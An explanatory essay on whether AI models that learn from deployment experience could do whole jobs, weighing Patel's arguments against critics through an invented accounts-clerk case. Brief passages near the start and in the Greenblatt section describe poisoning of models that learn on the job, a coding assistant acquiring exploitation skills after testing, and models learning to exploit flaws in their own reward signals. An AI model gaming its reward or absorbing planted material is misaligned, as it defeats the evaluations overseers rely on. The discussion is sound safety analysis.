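# Can AI systems learn from real work experience well enough to do whole jobs?

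## What it means to learn on the job, and what counts as a whole job

In artificial intelligence, on-the-job learning means lasting improvement from the ordinary work a system does for its users, including from their corrections and from results that appear weeks later. People learn this way in every occupation. Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly don't, or do so only in a limited form, because their developers stop training them before release. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and others think this is a main reason AI cannot yet take over whole jobs. Other people in the field expect that more training before release, or a good set of notes, will be enough without on-the-job learning. Much of the dispute depends on what in an AI system can change after release and what a job contains beyond its separate tasks.

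### How developers make a language model, and why they stop

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that controls how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them little by little until the network's output is useful. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, equates learning with this adjustment.

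Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, and its weights come to encode grammar, facts and much else. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model produces whole answers or sequences of actions, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from human ratings or, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

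After training, the developer freezes the model's weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, where deployment is when the released model does work for users. A coding assistant built this way can make the same mistake on a team's code after the team has corrected it a hundred times. The developer may well collect those corrections and train a new version on them, but the improvement arrives later, in a single update for every customer.

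In *What's so hard about continuous learning?*, the blogger Goedecke points out that developers could keep training a model on users' conversations with the pipeline they already have. He worries that the model would get worse, because training runs need people to notice when a run is going badly and back out, and an automatic process would have nobody to do this. New training can also overwrite old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Goedecke has no measurements, and his best evidence is indirect. When he wrote, AI coding companies were not selling the service of training a model on a customer's code, and he argues that they would have been if such training reliably taught the model to understand that code. This is a reasonable inference about the state of the market, but weak evidence about what better methods could do.

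Other reasons concern trust. When a government institute tests a frozen model for dangerous capabilities, users later get the same model that it tested. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment* describes a coding assistant that learns from security researchers and slowly picks up exploitation techniques it lacked when tested. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on updating models after release, covers the same problem for operators. By the time an operator wants to change a model, it has a benchmark report, a review by people paid to make the model misbehave, integration tests and perhaps an outside sign-off, all of which apply to one exact set of model weights. The paper treats the loss of that certification, rather than computing time, as the main constraint on updating.

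Goedecke adds the risk of poisoning. An attacker could plant harmful material where many models that learn on the job will read it, then wait until one of them gets access to payments. He also raises a problem with upgrades. What a model has learned about a company is stored in its weights, so the company may lose all of it when it switches to a newer model.

Better training methods might fix the quality problem, but the testing problem would remain even if every update were an improvement.

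### The context window and the harness

A frozen model can still use new information if that information is in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. This includes instructions, documents, the conversation so far and the results of the model's own actions. Transformer gives the window size for one of Google's older models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, as roughly 2 million tokens (fragments of words), or about 25 novels. If a company's rules for coding expenses are in the window, the model can apply them to the next invoice with its weights unchanged. This is in-context learning, which OpenAI first demonstrated with GPT-3 in 2020. By default, it lasts for one session. The next session starts with a fresh window, which won't contain the rules unless they are added again.

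The harness is the software around the model. It assembles the text in the model's context window, carries out the actions the model chooses, such as opening a file or sending an email, and stores whatever the system keeps between sessions. When Claude greets a returning user by name, the harness has fetched a stored line of text and placed it in the window. A model with a harness that lets it take actions is usually called an agent.

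### What counts as continual learning

Continual learning is lasting change during deployment that improves later work without destroying earlier abilities. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a paper that introduces a test of agents on sequences of professional assignments, puts the process into one line:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ (theta) stands for the weights and s for the stored state, which is everything the harness keeps outside the weights, such as notes and saved procedures. The experience e is the record the system can learn from at step n, including what it did, what happened, and any feedback. The update procedure U takes θ, s and e and produces the weights and stored state for the next step.

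Suppose an agent codes a toner delivery as equipment and a supervisor changes it to office supplies. The agent's entry and the correction make up eₙ. The harness can add a line about toner to a notes file, which changes s but not θ. A training step could instead change the weights so that the model codes toner correctly without a note. A system could also do both. If it does neither, then θₙ₊₁ = θₙ and sₙ₊₁ = sₙ, and the supervisor will have to make the same correction again.

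Not everybody accepts the first route as learning. Goedecke excludes notes outright, comparing them to the tattoos in *Memento*, a film about a man who cannot form new memories and inks clues onto his skin. *Teaching AI to learn* also refers to the film. By contrast, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that lasting learning does not strictly require changes to the weights, and that the proper test of a memory is whether it improves what the agent does next. The wider definition seems better for questions about jobs, because an employer cares whether next month's invoices are correct and has little reason to care where the lesson is stored. It also lets experiments settle whether notes can carry as much as weights can, which the narrow definition would decide in advance.

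Where a system stores a lesson does affect how easily it can be corrected. An operator can delete a bad note, but nobody knows how to reliably remove one bad lesson from a model's weights.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort systems by what changes. Applied to the toner correction, their scheme looks like this:

| Kind of system | What changes | What becomes of the correction |
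|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | It has no effect on later answers |
| In-context | The text in the window | It holds until the session ends |
| Storage-based | Notes or other files outside the weights | A later session can fetch it |
| Parameter-based | The weights, or other built-in settings of the system | It affects later answers with no lookup |

They leave out new versions from the developer and one-off training that a customer orders, since neither is continuous or automatic. The in-context row is a borderline case because a correction lasts only as long as the session. A correction lost at the end of the workday is hardly lasting, but a session long enough to cover a three-month project would keep it for as long as it was needed.

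By this definition, many current agents clearly do learn after release, because something from deployment persists. Coding agents, for example, already keep files of instructions and saved procedures that they read at the start of each session. The questions that bear on jobs are matters of degree. One is how much the system learns from a single correction, since a training method may need a thousand examples to learn something about toner that a clerk may need to hear only once. The others are how long the lesson lasts, whether it carries over to printer paper, and what else gets worse in the meantime.

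Forgetting is a matter of degree, whether a system stores what it learns in notes or in weights. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning* describes "functional forgetting", in which an old note is still in the store but ranks so low in the search results that the agent never sees it. Summaries can also overwrite important details, and outdated notes accumulate and contradict newer ones. A system can therefore meet the persistence criterion and still learn poorly.

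Systems also differ in who decides which experience to keep. *Continual Learning Exam* describes five tiers. At the lowest, fixed rules determine what an agent stores, and at the highest, the agent picks its own research problems. The paper places current products such as Codex and Claude Cowork on the lowest tier, with signs of the second, where the agent chooses which experience to keep.

### A task and a whole job

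A whole job is everything one worker is responsible for over months. A task is a part of that job that someone could hand over with instructions and get back finished. Simple arithmetic shows that the distinction matters a great deal for the economics.

If AI can do 32 of the 40 hours of work in an accounts clerk's week, or 80%, and she has to do the other 8 herself, she can get through five such workloads in 40 hours. In general, if AI takes a share *a* of the hours, output per worker rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *a*), which is 5 at 80% and 20 at 95%. This limit assumes that the AI's share takes none of her time. If she spends 4 hours per workload checking the AI's work, each workload takes her 12 hours and the gain drops to about 3.3.

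Unless software can do all of a job's tasks, somebody still has to hold the job, but fewer people may be needed. An office of five clerks could need only one to process the same number of invoices. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* reports about 1.6 million of these jobs in 2024 and projects a 6% fall by 2034, because software is taking over tasks and letting fewer people do the same work. It also projects that the remaining clerks will do more analysis and advising.

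The calculation doesn't explain why the last 8 hours are hard to automate. Some of them may require a legal signature or a person in the building, which no amount of learning would change. The argument about on-the-job learning concerns the hours that are hard to automate because the work depends on things that only someone who has been doing the job would know.

### Six months in an accounts office

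In the summer of 1979, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman recorded clerks at work in the accounting office of a large corporation. *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (Suchman, 1983) describes the office's seven-step procedure for paying a bill. A purchase order goes out, and the office files a copy. The receiving department marks off the goods as they arrive. When the supplier's invoice comes in, a clerk matches the three documents, checks prices, quantities and tax, starts the payment, and files everything behind a copy of the check.

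Then an overdue invoice arrived for items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order. The purchase order was missing. The receiving record showed that all eight items had come, but the paid file held invoices only for items 3 and 8, and the supplier said this bill was the last. By these records, the company seemed to owe for six items. The clerk and her supervisor went through the files together until the clerk noticed that the invoice for item 8 was marked page 2 and that page 1 was missing. The tax on page 2 was $117, too much for the three units listed at $156, so it must have covered other goods on the missing page. That meant the company had already paid for items 1, 2, 4 and 5. The supervisor told her to call the supplier, promise payment for items 6 and 7, and ask for the missing page in return.

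None of this was in the seven steps. Suchman concludes that such procedures specify the intended result but not how to reach it. The clerk's work was to find out what the procedure meant for this particular bill.

Now imagine a new clerk in a similar office today. Official statistics put her occupation under "moderate-term" training, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics defines as more than one month and up to twelve, typically beside an experienced colleague. She is an invented figure, but her duties come from the bureau's description and her office owes a lot to Suchman's. On her first day she gets a manual with the seven steps in it. Over the next six months she learns, among other things:

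- That a missing purchase order is usually in the pile of problem cases on the top shelf, and that one supplier's billing office will sort out almost anything by phone if she has the order number ready.
- How the firm separates repairs from equipment. Her supervisor recodes a forklift repair in the third week and doesn't explain. After two more corrections she works out the rule, which is that anything that extends a machine's life counts as equipment.
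- Which discrepancies to settle herself. Clerks correct small errors and take major ones to senior staff, but nobody has told her where the line is. It turns out to depend on the supplier: her supervisor lets a $40 freight charge through from one firm and wants to hear about $5 from another, because the two companies are in a dispute.
- That a supplier who reissues an invoice may give it a new number. She finds this out in month four, when a refund arrives for a bill that she paid twice in her fifth week. From then on she compares amounts as well as numbers.
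- What a file has to look like to an outside auditor who has never met her and assumes nothing.
- Which overdue notices to worry about. Most have simply crossed with a payment in the post, but one small supplier sends them only when it is about to stop deliveries.

*Continual Learning Exam* builds its assignments around five kinds of knowledge that carry over from one piece of work to the next, and her list includes examples of all five. She has learned to use the office's tools and to connect old records with new bills. She also has a strategy for avoiding double payments, has a sense of her supervisor's preferences, and knows the firm's accounting conventions.

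A patient supervisor could have written down perhaps half of this before she arrived. The rule about forklifts would fit in a sentence. But nobody in the office knew about the problem that led to the double payment until she ran into it, and she might struggle to explain, even to herself, how she tells a routine overdue notice from a serious one.

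## The argument that whole jobs require learning from experience

Dwarkesh Patel's staff learned their work much as the accounts clerk learned hers. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel explained why he still hired people after trying to hand some of that work to language models. He estimated that he had spent more than 100 hours building tools to clean up automatic transcripts, choose clips to post and help him write essays. He rated the results five out of ten, even though short tasks with text as both input and output should suit a language model better than almost any other work.

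Patel's editors, meanwhile, had become extremely good. They had noticed what the audience responded to and what excited him, and they kept improving how they worked. A model could do a little of this within one session. When he drafted an essay with one, its first few paragraphs would be bad, but after he replaced them with his own, its suggestions would improve. When the session ended, the model lost what it had learned about his taste. Patel thinks the ability to build up context makes people useful at work more than raw intelligence does.

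He concluded that if AI progress stopped that day, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear, even if companies kept collecting data about office tasks. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI would do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices. He also gave even odds that by 2032 it would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does.

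### From one complaint to a general argument

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel extended this to work in general. He had been at dinner with an AI researcher and a biologist, and the biologist had recently been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that a model could easily be trained to do it. Patel thought this missed what makes the biologist valuable. He argued that a model would need training to recognize macrophages on slides prepared the way her lab prepares them, then more training for the lab's next small task, and that another lab would need different training. The biologist can learn each task from an explanation or from practice, without anyone having to build anything.

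In the third essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel argues that the most valuable information for a model becomes available only once it is at work: what is going on in the organisation, what people there want from the model, and which mistakes it tends to make. He compares current models to a brilliant graduate student who gets more and more classroom case studies but never an internship.

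Patel doesn't number his steps, but together the essays amount to this:

1. A job consists of a great many small demands, which differ between workplaces and change from day to day.
2. Much of what those demands require comes to light only through doing the work.
3. Building a training pipeline for each demand costs more than it returns.
4. A worker, human or artificial, therefore has to learn from scarce and ambiguous experience.
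5. Present AI systems learn poorly from such experience.
6. Present AI systems will therefore do many tasks and no whole jobs.

Over the year Patel became more specific about the obstacle and more hopeful about overcoming it. In June 2025 he saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into a language model. In December he expected AI companies to release something they would call continual learning during 2026, with human-level learning perhaps another five to ten years away. By June 2026 he no longer thought the design of the models was the main bottleneck. He thought the difficulty was sample efficiency, or how much a learner improves per unit of experience, and he tied it to grindability, his word for how far a task can be reset and retried many times.

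He also sketched an agent that might exist at the end of 2027. It would work alongside someone for a week, get a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and have the lessons of the good weeks trained into its weights. That would put the first useful version much earlier than the first essay had suggested, but it doesn't contradict the bet on 2032, which was about learning as well as a person does.

### How much of a job is local

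Patel writes that every day a worker does a hundred things that need judgement and context picked up on the job. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, doubts that this describes most office work. He calls Patel a 99th-percentile performer whose work is probably harder to automate than most, and says that most white-collar hours are spent on work that isn't bespoke and doesn't teach people anything subtle. He also quotes Matt Reardon, another commentator, who accuses Patel of assuming that the work he knows best is harder than average to automate. None of the three estimates how many hours of work fit Patel's description.

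If Mowshowitz is right that AI can do nine of every ten hours of the clerk's work, the clerk could produce at most ten times as much. Employment could then fall by 90% without AI taking over any whole job, because people would still have to do the remaining work, such as sorting out an invoice with a missing page.

So this objection weakens Patel's figure of 25% more than his premise about local demands. To defend the figure, he must claim that the lack of learning also spoils ordinary tasks, and he does. He says that Claude 4 Opus could rewrite his transcripts, but that he hired a person because the model would never learn how he likes them. That seems right for a podcast with a distinctive style, but it is less convincing for routine invoices, where the customer has few preferences to learn.

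### What a model that had seen thousands of offices would still have to learn

A model would need to learn less on the job than a new clerk does in her first six months, because much of what surprises her is already well known in her occupation. Suppliers reissue bills under new numbers in many firms, and her rule for telling repairs from equipment is close to ordinary accounting practice. A model trained on the records of thousands of offices could compare both amounts and invoice numbers from its first day, and would probably never make the double payment.

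Other lessons are facts about one office. A model can't learn from other firms' records that her company is in a dispute with a particular supplier, or which shelf holds the problem cases. Wide experience still helps by narrowing the possibilities. Suppose a newcomer can imagine 16 equally likely rules for which discrepancies her supervisor wants to hear about. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the list, so she needs four answers (log₂ 16 = 4). If a model knows from other offices that only two of the 16 rules are at all likely, it needs only one answer, but it can't do without that one. It will need another when the dispute ends and the rule changes.

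Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the forecast *AI 2027*, thinks that pooled experience could do much more than this. In a comment on the December essay, he suggests judging all the deployed copies of a model as one learner. Tens of thousands of copies collect data, and the collective identifies a skill it lacks, builds environments to practise it, and updates the model. The collective might need a thousand times as much data as a person and still learn a new job sooner. He makes an exception for skills that can't be practised in many places at once, such as winning a war.

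Patel partly agrees. He expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal each, the next thousand less, and the millionth perhaps nothing important that the others had missed. But these diminishing returns apply to the knowledge consultants have in common, and each client's affairs would still be new.

Most firms keep their ledgers and email private, so to train a model on the work of thousands of offices, a developer would have to gather the data from customers, some of whom will refuse. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel expects AI companies to subsidise customers who allow training on their sessions and perhaps to withhold the best models from those who don't. Training on pooled sessions is itself a way of learning from real work, done centrally and in batches. If it succeeds, each copy of the model will need to learn much less on its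 own, though probably still something.

### The price of teaching one small skill

The macrophage example depends on how the cost of building a training pipeline compares with the cost of the biologist's time, but Patel gives no figures. To use invented ones, if the biologist spends ten minutes a day on the task and her time costs $50 an hour, the task costs her lab about $2,080 over a year of 250 working days. A training pipeline that takes an engineer two weeks at $100 an hour costs $8,000. The pipeline would take almost four years to pay for itself, and the lab may well change how it prepares slides before then.

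Nearly all of that $8,000 is human labour, though. If an AI agent could build the same pipeline for $200, the lab would recover the money in about five weeks. In a related comment on the June 2025 essay, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, said he thought simple fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) with a bit of reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcast problems, and that an AI could probably run the training itself. Nobody had yet made this into an easy-to-use feature.

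Patel had considered a similar idea, in which a model turns his feedback into practice problems and trains on them, and thought it sounded really hard. A year later he took up a related idea called "dreaming", in which a model builds a simulation of its workplace and practices there, though he still calls it speculative.

Even if the engineering became cheap, people would still have to supply the examples. The biologist would have to say which dots are macrophages, perhaps hundreds of times. Many office lessons don't come with hundreds of cases; the clerk's supervisor, for example, corrected three entries. Patel's premise about cost is therefore less independent than it looks in the list. It holds as long as people have to build the pipelines or training needs many examples, and AI progress could remove the first condition well before the second.

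Mowshowitz points out that training people is expensive too, and that in many jobs a new employee isn't profitable for years. He cites an estimate from Claude Opus, which he finds reasonable, that people spend one hour learning for every two hours working, with slightly less than half of the learning done on the job. A language model's estimate is weak evidence, but his general point is sound. An employer who spent as much on adapting an AI system as on training a junior employee could pay for a lot of adaptation. Mowshowitz adds that others could copy the results, which is an advantage for skills that many firms want. It helps little with the macrophage task, because few others would buy a classifier fitted to one lab's slides.

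### What the labs' spending shows

Patel also treats the behaviour of AI companies as evidence. A supply chain of firms sells them practice environments in which a model learns, for example, to navigate a web browser or write a financial model in Excel. Patel calls this "pre-baking" and argues that it is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, since people don't rehearse every program they might use before they start work. If models won't soon learn this way, he argues, artificial general intelligence (AGI) isn't close. He defines AGI here as the ability to automate completely 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the effort to the era of expert systems, when engineers paid specialists for their knowledge and wrote it into programs as rules.

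One reply is that all this training is meant to create an automated AI researcher, and that a million copies of it will then work out how to learn from experience. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. He adds that nobody needs to teach a model PowerPoint to automate AI research. Kokotajlo answers that the system wouldn't need that insight itself. If it wrote all the code and helped analyse experiments, it could speed up ordinary research, so that the remaining 5 to 15 years of work might take 1 to 3 years.

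Another reply is that teaching a skill once, in training, is more efficient than teaching it again for every customer. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but he argues that people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to a company.

That concession already explains much of the spending. A company that expected on-the-job learning in three years would still want to sell a model that can use Excel this year. Patel's June 2026 essay also contains a better reason for pre-baking than any he considered in December. An agent can't get experience until somebody is willing to deploy it, and he credits training on checkable tasks with making agents competent enough for that. On this account, pre-baking resembles school. Some jobs require a lot of school first, as Mowshowitz says of American doctors, who complete a college degree, four years of medical school and a residency.

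Public statements by people at the labs don't fit the charge either. According to Transformer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that his company had some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Both have reasons to sound optimistic, and in August 2026 Patel was still writing about working continual learning as a future event. But a lab would buy practice environments whether or not it shared Amodei's view, so the purchases are poor evidence of what it expects.

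### How badly present systems learn

Mowshowitz attributes much of Patel's disappointment to how Patel uses the models. He argues that if a few paragraphs of Patel's prose improve a model's suggestions, Patel could load a selection of such passages at the start of every session. Patel had also complained that the coding agent Claude Code would undo an optimisation they had worked out together, because the agent's summary of the session had left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz would explain the reason in a code comment, as programmers do for one another.

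In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2025) also thinks that language models pick up subtle context very fast. He found ChatGPT's memory feature much improved and expected it to start to seem magical with the models of the following 18 months, which have not yet passed.

These arguments don't show how well the remedies work. Mowshowitz says the code comments should help, but he doesn't know yet whether they do. Patel was comparing professional editors with tools he had built himself on the models of early 2025. Neither side ran a fair test, which would give an editor and a well-equipped model the same six months of feedback.

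Greenblatt agreed with much of Patel's June 2025 essay, including its scepticism about mass white-collar automation without further progress, but not with the view that reinforcement learning is unlike the way people learn. Patel had said his editors would never have become so good if he'd had to build a practice environment for each part of their work. Greenblatt thinks people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly, because a colleague tells them or they look at the result, and then adjust. A developer could train an AI on the same two signals.

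He thinks this would work worse today for two reasons. Current models' judgements of their own work are a poor training signal, because a model trained to satisfy them may learn to exploit their flaws. The models also learn too little from each update. He regards both as differences of degree and says AI systems are improving at both.

This in effect accepts that present systems learn poorly but disputes the forecast. By June 2026 the two men agreed much more, since Patel too had come to see sample efficiency as central. He says models have a millionth of a person's sample efficiency during training, but he cites no measurement. If models differ from people only in degree, ordinary progress may close the gap. But a gap that large could take a long time to close, and matching a clerk who needs three corrections is a demanding standard.

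### From poor learning to unfinished jobs

Even if present systems learn badly, it doesn't follow that they won't do whole jobs. Greenblatt argues that something other than a lack of on-the-job learning holds AI back on many useful tasks, and he thinks this is true of most of them. His example was software engineering. In June 2025, AI agents couldn't match people who had three hours for a programming task, usually because the agents were confused or bad at acting on their own. Even a lot of experience with a particular company's code wouldn't have helped much.

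This is compatible with Patel's conclusion, because a model can lack two things that a job requires. But it suggests that learning was not yet the main obstacle when Patel first wrote. The objection has probably weakened since. When Patel laid out the labs' case a year later, he said that models were solving more ambitious problems over longer and longer spans, and that anybody who used them for coding knew it. As agents become less confused, failures to learn should make up a larger share of their remaining failures.

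Greenblatt's forecast for AI research conflicts with the conclusion more directly. He expects AI research and development to be fully automated before AI matches the best people at learning from little experience. By his figures, a human lifetime of thought takes about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and training runs would soon use 10²⁷, over 3,000 times as many. A system that learned as efficiently as the best people, using as much computation as a brain, would therefore become vastly superhuman almost at once. He thinks developers will use substitutes first, such as building many practice environments, using more computation on each piece of feedback, and having one model learn on behalf of all its copies. If he is right, systems that learn much less efficiently than people will do at least one demanding job. These systems would still learn, so the forecast counts against the claim that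 whole jobs require human-level learning but is compatible with the weaker claim that they require some learning.

Lambert rejects the goal of making language models more like people. He compares the industry to one that has stopped trying to build a bird and is turning the Wright brothers' aircraft into a Boeing 737. He says drop-in replacements for human workers aren't necessary for AGI and may not even be what we want. Mowshowitz similarly expects that when models don't fit into a job designed for a person, businesses will build around what the models can do.

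As a forecast about employment, Patel's argument is weakest where a firm can redesign the work. A firm could refuse any invoice without an order number and accept bills only in a standard electronic form, in which page 1 can't go missing. It would then need much less of the investigation that Suchman recorded in 1979, and it might eliminate the clerk's position without any system learning to do her job. Redesign works less well when the problems come from people the firm doesn't control, such as a supplier with a grievance or an auditor with unusual questions. Patel's conclusion is safest for jobs that consist largely of dealing with such people.

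### The weak claim and the strong claim

The essays contain a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that an AI system must retain some of what it learns to do a whole job, whether in its weights, in notes or in a session that lasts as long as the job requires. The strong claim is that its weights must change. Patel came close to the strong claim in *8 Predictions* in August 2026, when he wrote that AIs can't do whole jobs as competently as people if they can only pass text files from one session to the next.

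| Premise | Weak claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs contain many local, changing demands | Needed | Needed |
| Some of what they require comes to light only through the work | Needed | Needed |
| Training in advance for each demand costs too much | Needed | Needed |
| Notes and long contexts can't carry the lessons | Not needed | Needed |
| Present systems learn poorly | Not needed | Not needed |

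Both claims are about what a whole job requires, so neither depends on how good today's systems are. The argument uses its premise about today's systems only to predict that they will fall short.

All three critics can accept the weak claim. Lambert says that language model systems will of course learn continually, only not as people do. Mowshowitz proposes curated examples and code comments, which are ways to make a lesson last. Greenblatt finds it very plausible that better continual learning will develop from in-context learning. The weak claim is also hard to deny for a job like the clerk's, because even a model trained on every other accounts office would have to learn how this one works and retain what it learned.

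The strong claim needs the extra premise about notes, which Patel supports mainly with an analogy. A student who has never played the saxophone tries once, writes down what went wrong and leaves. The next student, also a beginner, reads the notes and tries. Patel says that no series of notes, however long, would let a later student play well at the first attempt, and that many workplace skills will turn out to be the same.

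Mowshowitz isn't sure that even the saxophone case is impossible. Someone teaching a language model can restart it from the same state as many times as he likes, with up to millions of tokens of instructions. Those instructions can include working programs. Mowshowitz is confident that, with enough attempts and the right equipment, he could write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone essentially perfectly. The skill would then be in the code, so it wouldn't have to be in the model's weights or in a written description.

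The analogy is also weak because the students in the queue are beginners, whereas a language model arrives at an office already able to read, calculate and write a polite letter. It is more like an experienced saxophonist joining a new band, who can get a long way with the set list and a page about the bandleader's habits. The page might leave out judgement that people struggle to put into words, such as the editors' sense of what will excite Patel or the clerk's sense of which overdue notice is serious. A system could instead store past cases, such as two hundred old notices with a record of what followed each, but it would take experiments to find out whether a model can draw the right lesson from them.

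Patel gives two further reasons in the June 2026 essay. First, the memory a model needs for its context grows with everything it takes in, which he thinks can't scale. This is an engineering limit that may change. Second, he argues that people don't learn this way but compress experience into intuitions, which helps them generalise. This would persuade Lambert only if Patel could show that a model can do the same compression only by changing its weights.

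A good deal of money depends on which claim is right, because notes are cheap to keep for each customer and separate weights are expensive to run. Hardware runs a set of weights efficiently only when thousands of requests share it at once. Patel estimates that a large company could generate enough traffic to justify its own version of a model, while a version for a single user might need a hundred or more times as much computing. Small add-on sets of weights might avoid most of this extra computing, if they can hold what the model needs to learn at a company. If they can't, a version for an accounts office with five clerks would be about as inefficient as one for a single user.

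## What feedback at work tells a learner

The accounts clerk paid a bill twice in her fifth week and found out in month four. That feedback came very late, but it was easy to interpret because the refund was for one particular bill. Her supervisor's silent change to the forklift entry came much sooner, but several different rules could have explained it. It is tempting to call both kinds of feedback messy. The word covers at least six separate properties, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another:

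- Sparse feedback comes rarely. A recruiter who fills four senior posts a year gets four results a year.
- Delayed feedback comes long after the decision, as the clerk's refund did.
- Ambiguous feedback fits several explanations. A shop changes its prices and its window display in the same week, and sales rise.
- Work is unverifiable when nobody can check whether it was good. An adviser talks a client out of a merger, and nobody will ever know how the merger would have gone.
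- A non-stationary workplace changes while the learner is still learning about it. Once the clerk's firm settles its dispute with the supplier, her supervisor no longer wants to hear about a $5 discrepancy.
- A reset-free situation happens only once. A lawyer who offends a witness can't start the questioning again in front of a jury that has forgotten it.

An agency can make up for sparse feedback by pooling the results of 50 recruiters. But pooling doesn't make results arrive any sooner, and it can't show what would have happened after a merger that never took place. Delay is also more harmful when the market is changing, because a lesson that takes two years to arrive may no longer apply.

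### Workplaces that change and can't be reset

Reinforcement learning traditionally assumes a world with fixed rules, in which the learner can return to an earlier state. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that these assumptions rarely hold for a system at work. In their model, what the system observes next depends on its latest action and on all earlier actions and observations. Every action makes this history longer, so the system never faces exactly the same situation twice.

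They list four ways such a world changes after the system is released. The system's own actions may change it, as when a recommendation system alters its users' tastes. Outside conditions such as the season or the law may change. The people in charge may want something different, and events may occur that were unlike anything in training.

Behdin and colleagues call a deployment "measurable" if a reliable score for the system's actions remains available. They argue that if the world is also too complex to master in advance, the best system never stops learning. One of their examples is the ride company Lyft, which in 2021 began using the results of its matches between drivers and riders to update its matching method. They report that this added more than $30 million a year in revenue. Another example is Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and learns from which suggestions they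 accept.

Both companies get hundreds of millions of quick, clear results. Behdin and colleagues accept that their argument doesn't cover systems without a score they can trust. They mention a robot vacuum cleaner. Engineers can measure it in every way at the factory, but it gets only occasional feedback in a home. Feedback in an accounts office is more like feedback in a home. Their case for learning after release is therefore strong for work like Lyft's, but it leaves open how a system could learn most office jobs.

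### From silence to a demonstration

People at work rarely give scores. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, regards the user as the ideal judge of an agent's work but notes that users don't usually give a numerical score. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, make the same observation about deployed models in general. The feedback is text, such as a description of an error, and the developer usually can't access the customer's systems to retry the task.

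The clerk might get any of the following after coding the forklift repair as an ordinary repair:

| Feedback | What happens | What she can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nobody mentions the entry | Very little, since perhaps nobody looked |
| Pass or fail | A month-end check rejects it | The entry is wrong |
| Edit | Her supervisor changes it to equipment | The right code for this entry |
| Spoken correction | Her supervisor says that work which extends a machine's life counts as equipment | A rule for other entries |
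| Demonstration | Her supervisor codes a whole batch while she watches | Every step, including some that nobody would think to mention |

What a learner can infer from silence depends on how much of the work is checked. Suppose the clerk is 70% sure that an entry is right, and her supervisor checks one entry in twenty and mentions every error she finds. If the clerk hears nothing, she should be only about 71% sure. If the supervisor checked every entry, the clerk could treat silence as a pass.

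In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) calculated how much richer feedback can help. In their example, a learner has to find a hidden solution with L steps and S possible choices at each step. If the learner is told only whether the whole solution is right, the difficulty (roughly, the number of attempts needed) grows as Sᴸ. It grows as S × L if the feedback also gives the position of the first mistake, and as L if it gives the correct choice there too. With a full demonstration, the difficulty is constant. For four steps with ten choices each, this means roughly 10,000, 40, 4 and 1 attempts, respectively.

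Their proofs rest on assumptions that offices don't always meet. The feedback must be unbiased, so the proofs don't cover a supervisor who has the rule wrong. The learner must be able to tell which explanations the feedback rules out, and the true explanation must be among those it considers. The ranking also applies to solving the same problem again. For next month's invoices, a spoken rule may help more than a demonstration, because it covers cases that weren't in the batch.

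Rich feedback is also rarer. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for training agents while people use them, separates evaluative feedback, which shows how good an action was, from directive feedback, which shows how to change it. "Thanks, looks good" is purely evaluative, whereas "you should have checked the file first" is also directive. A second model reads whatever follows each of the agent's actions. It rates each action it judges as good, bad or neutral, but only some actions also yield a hint about what to change. *Learning on the Job* (2026) finds a similar contrast in ordinary business, where a customer may only confirm that a problem is solved, or an expert may write out what the agent should have done.

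### Working out which action caused a result

Suppose a customer cancels a contract after six months in which the account manager made 20 decisions about prices, delivery dates and the tone of emails. Even with only two options per decision, about a million sequences were possible (2²⁰), and the cancellation shows only that this one ended badly. Working out which decisions mattered, if any did, is called credit assignment. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents for professional work, describes the same difficulty in tasks with many steps that depend on one another.

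Feedback on each step can make credit assignment easier. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) provides it for agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. If an action produces the reply "Nothing happens", the agent scores −1 for that step. If the reply shows that the agent opened or picked something up, it scores +1. The method uses these scores alongside the final result. The step scores are crude, because an agent that picks up the wrong object can still score +1. In an office, many of the worst mistakes produce no error message. When the clerk paid the bill twice, both payments would have looked normal on her screen.

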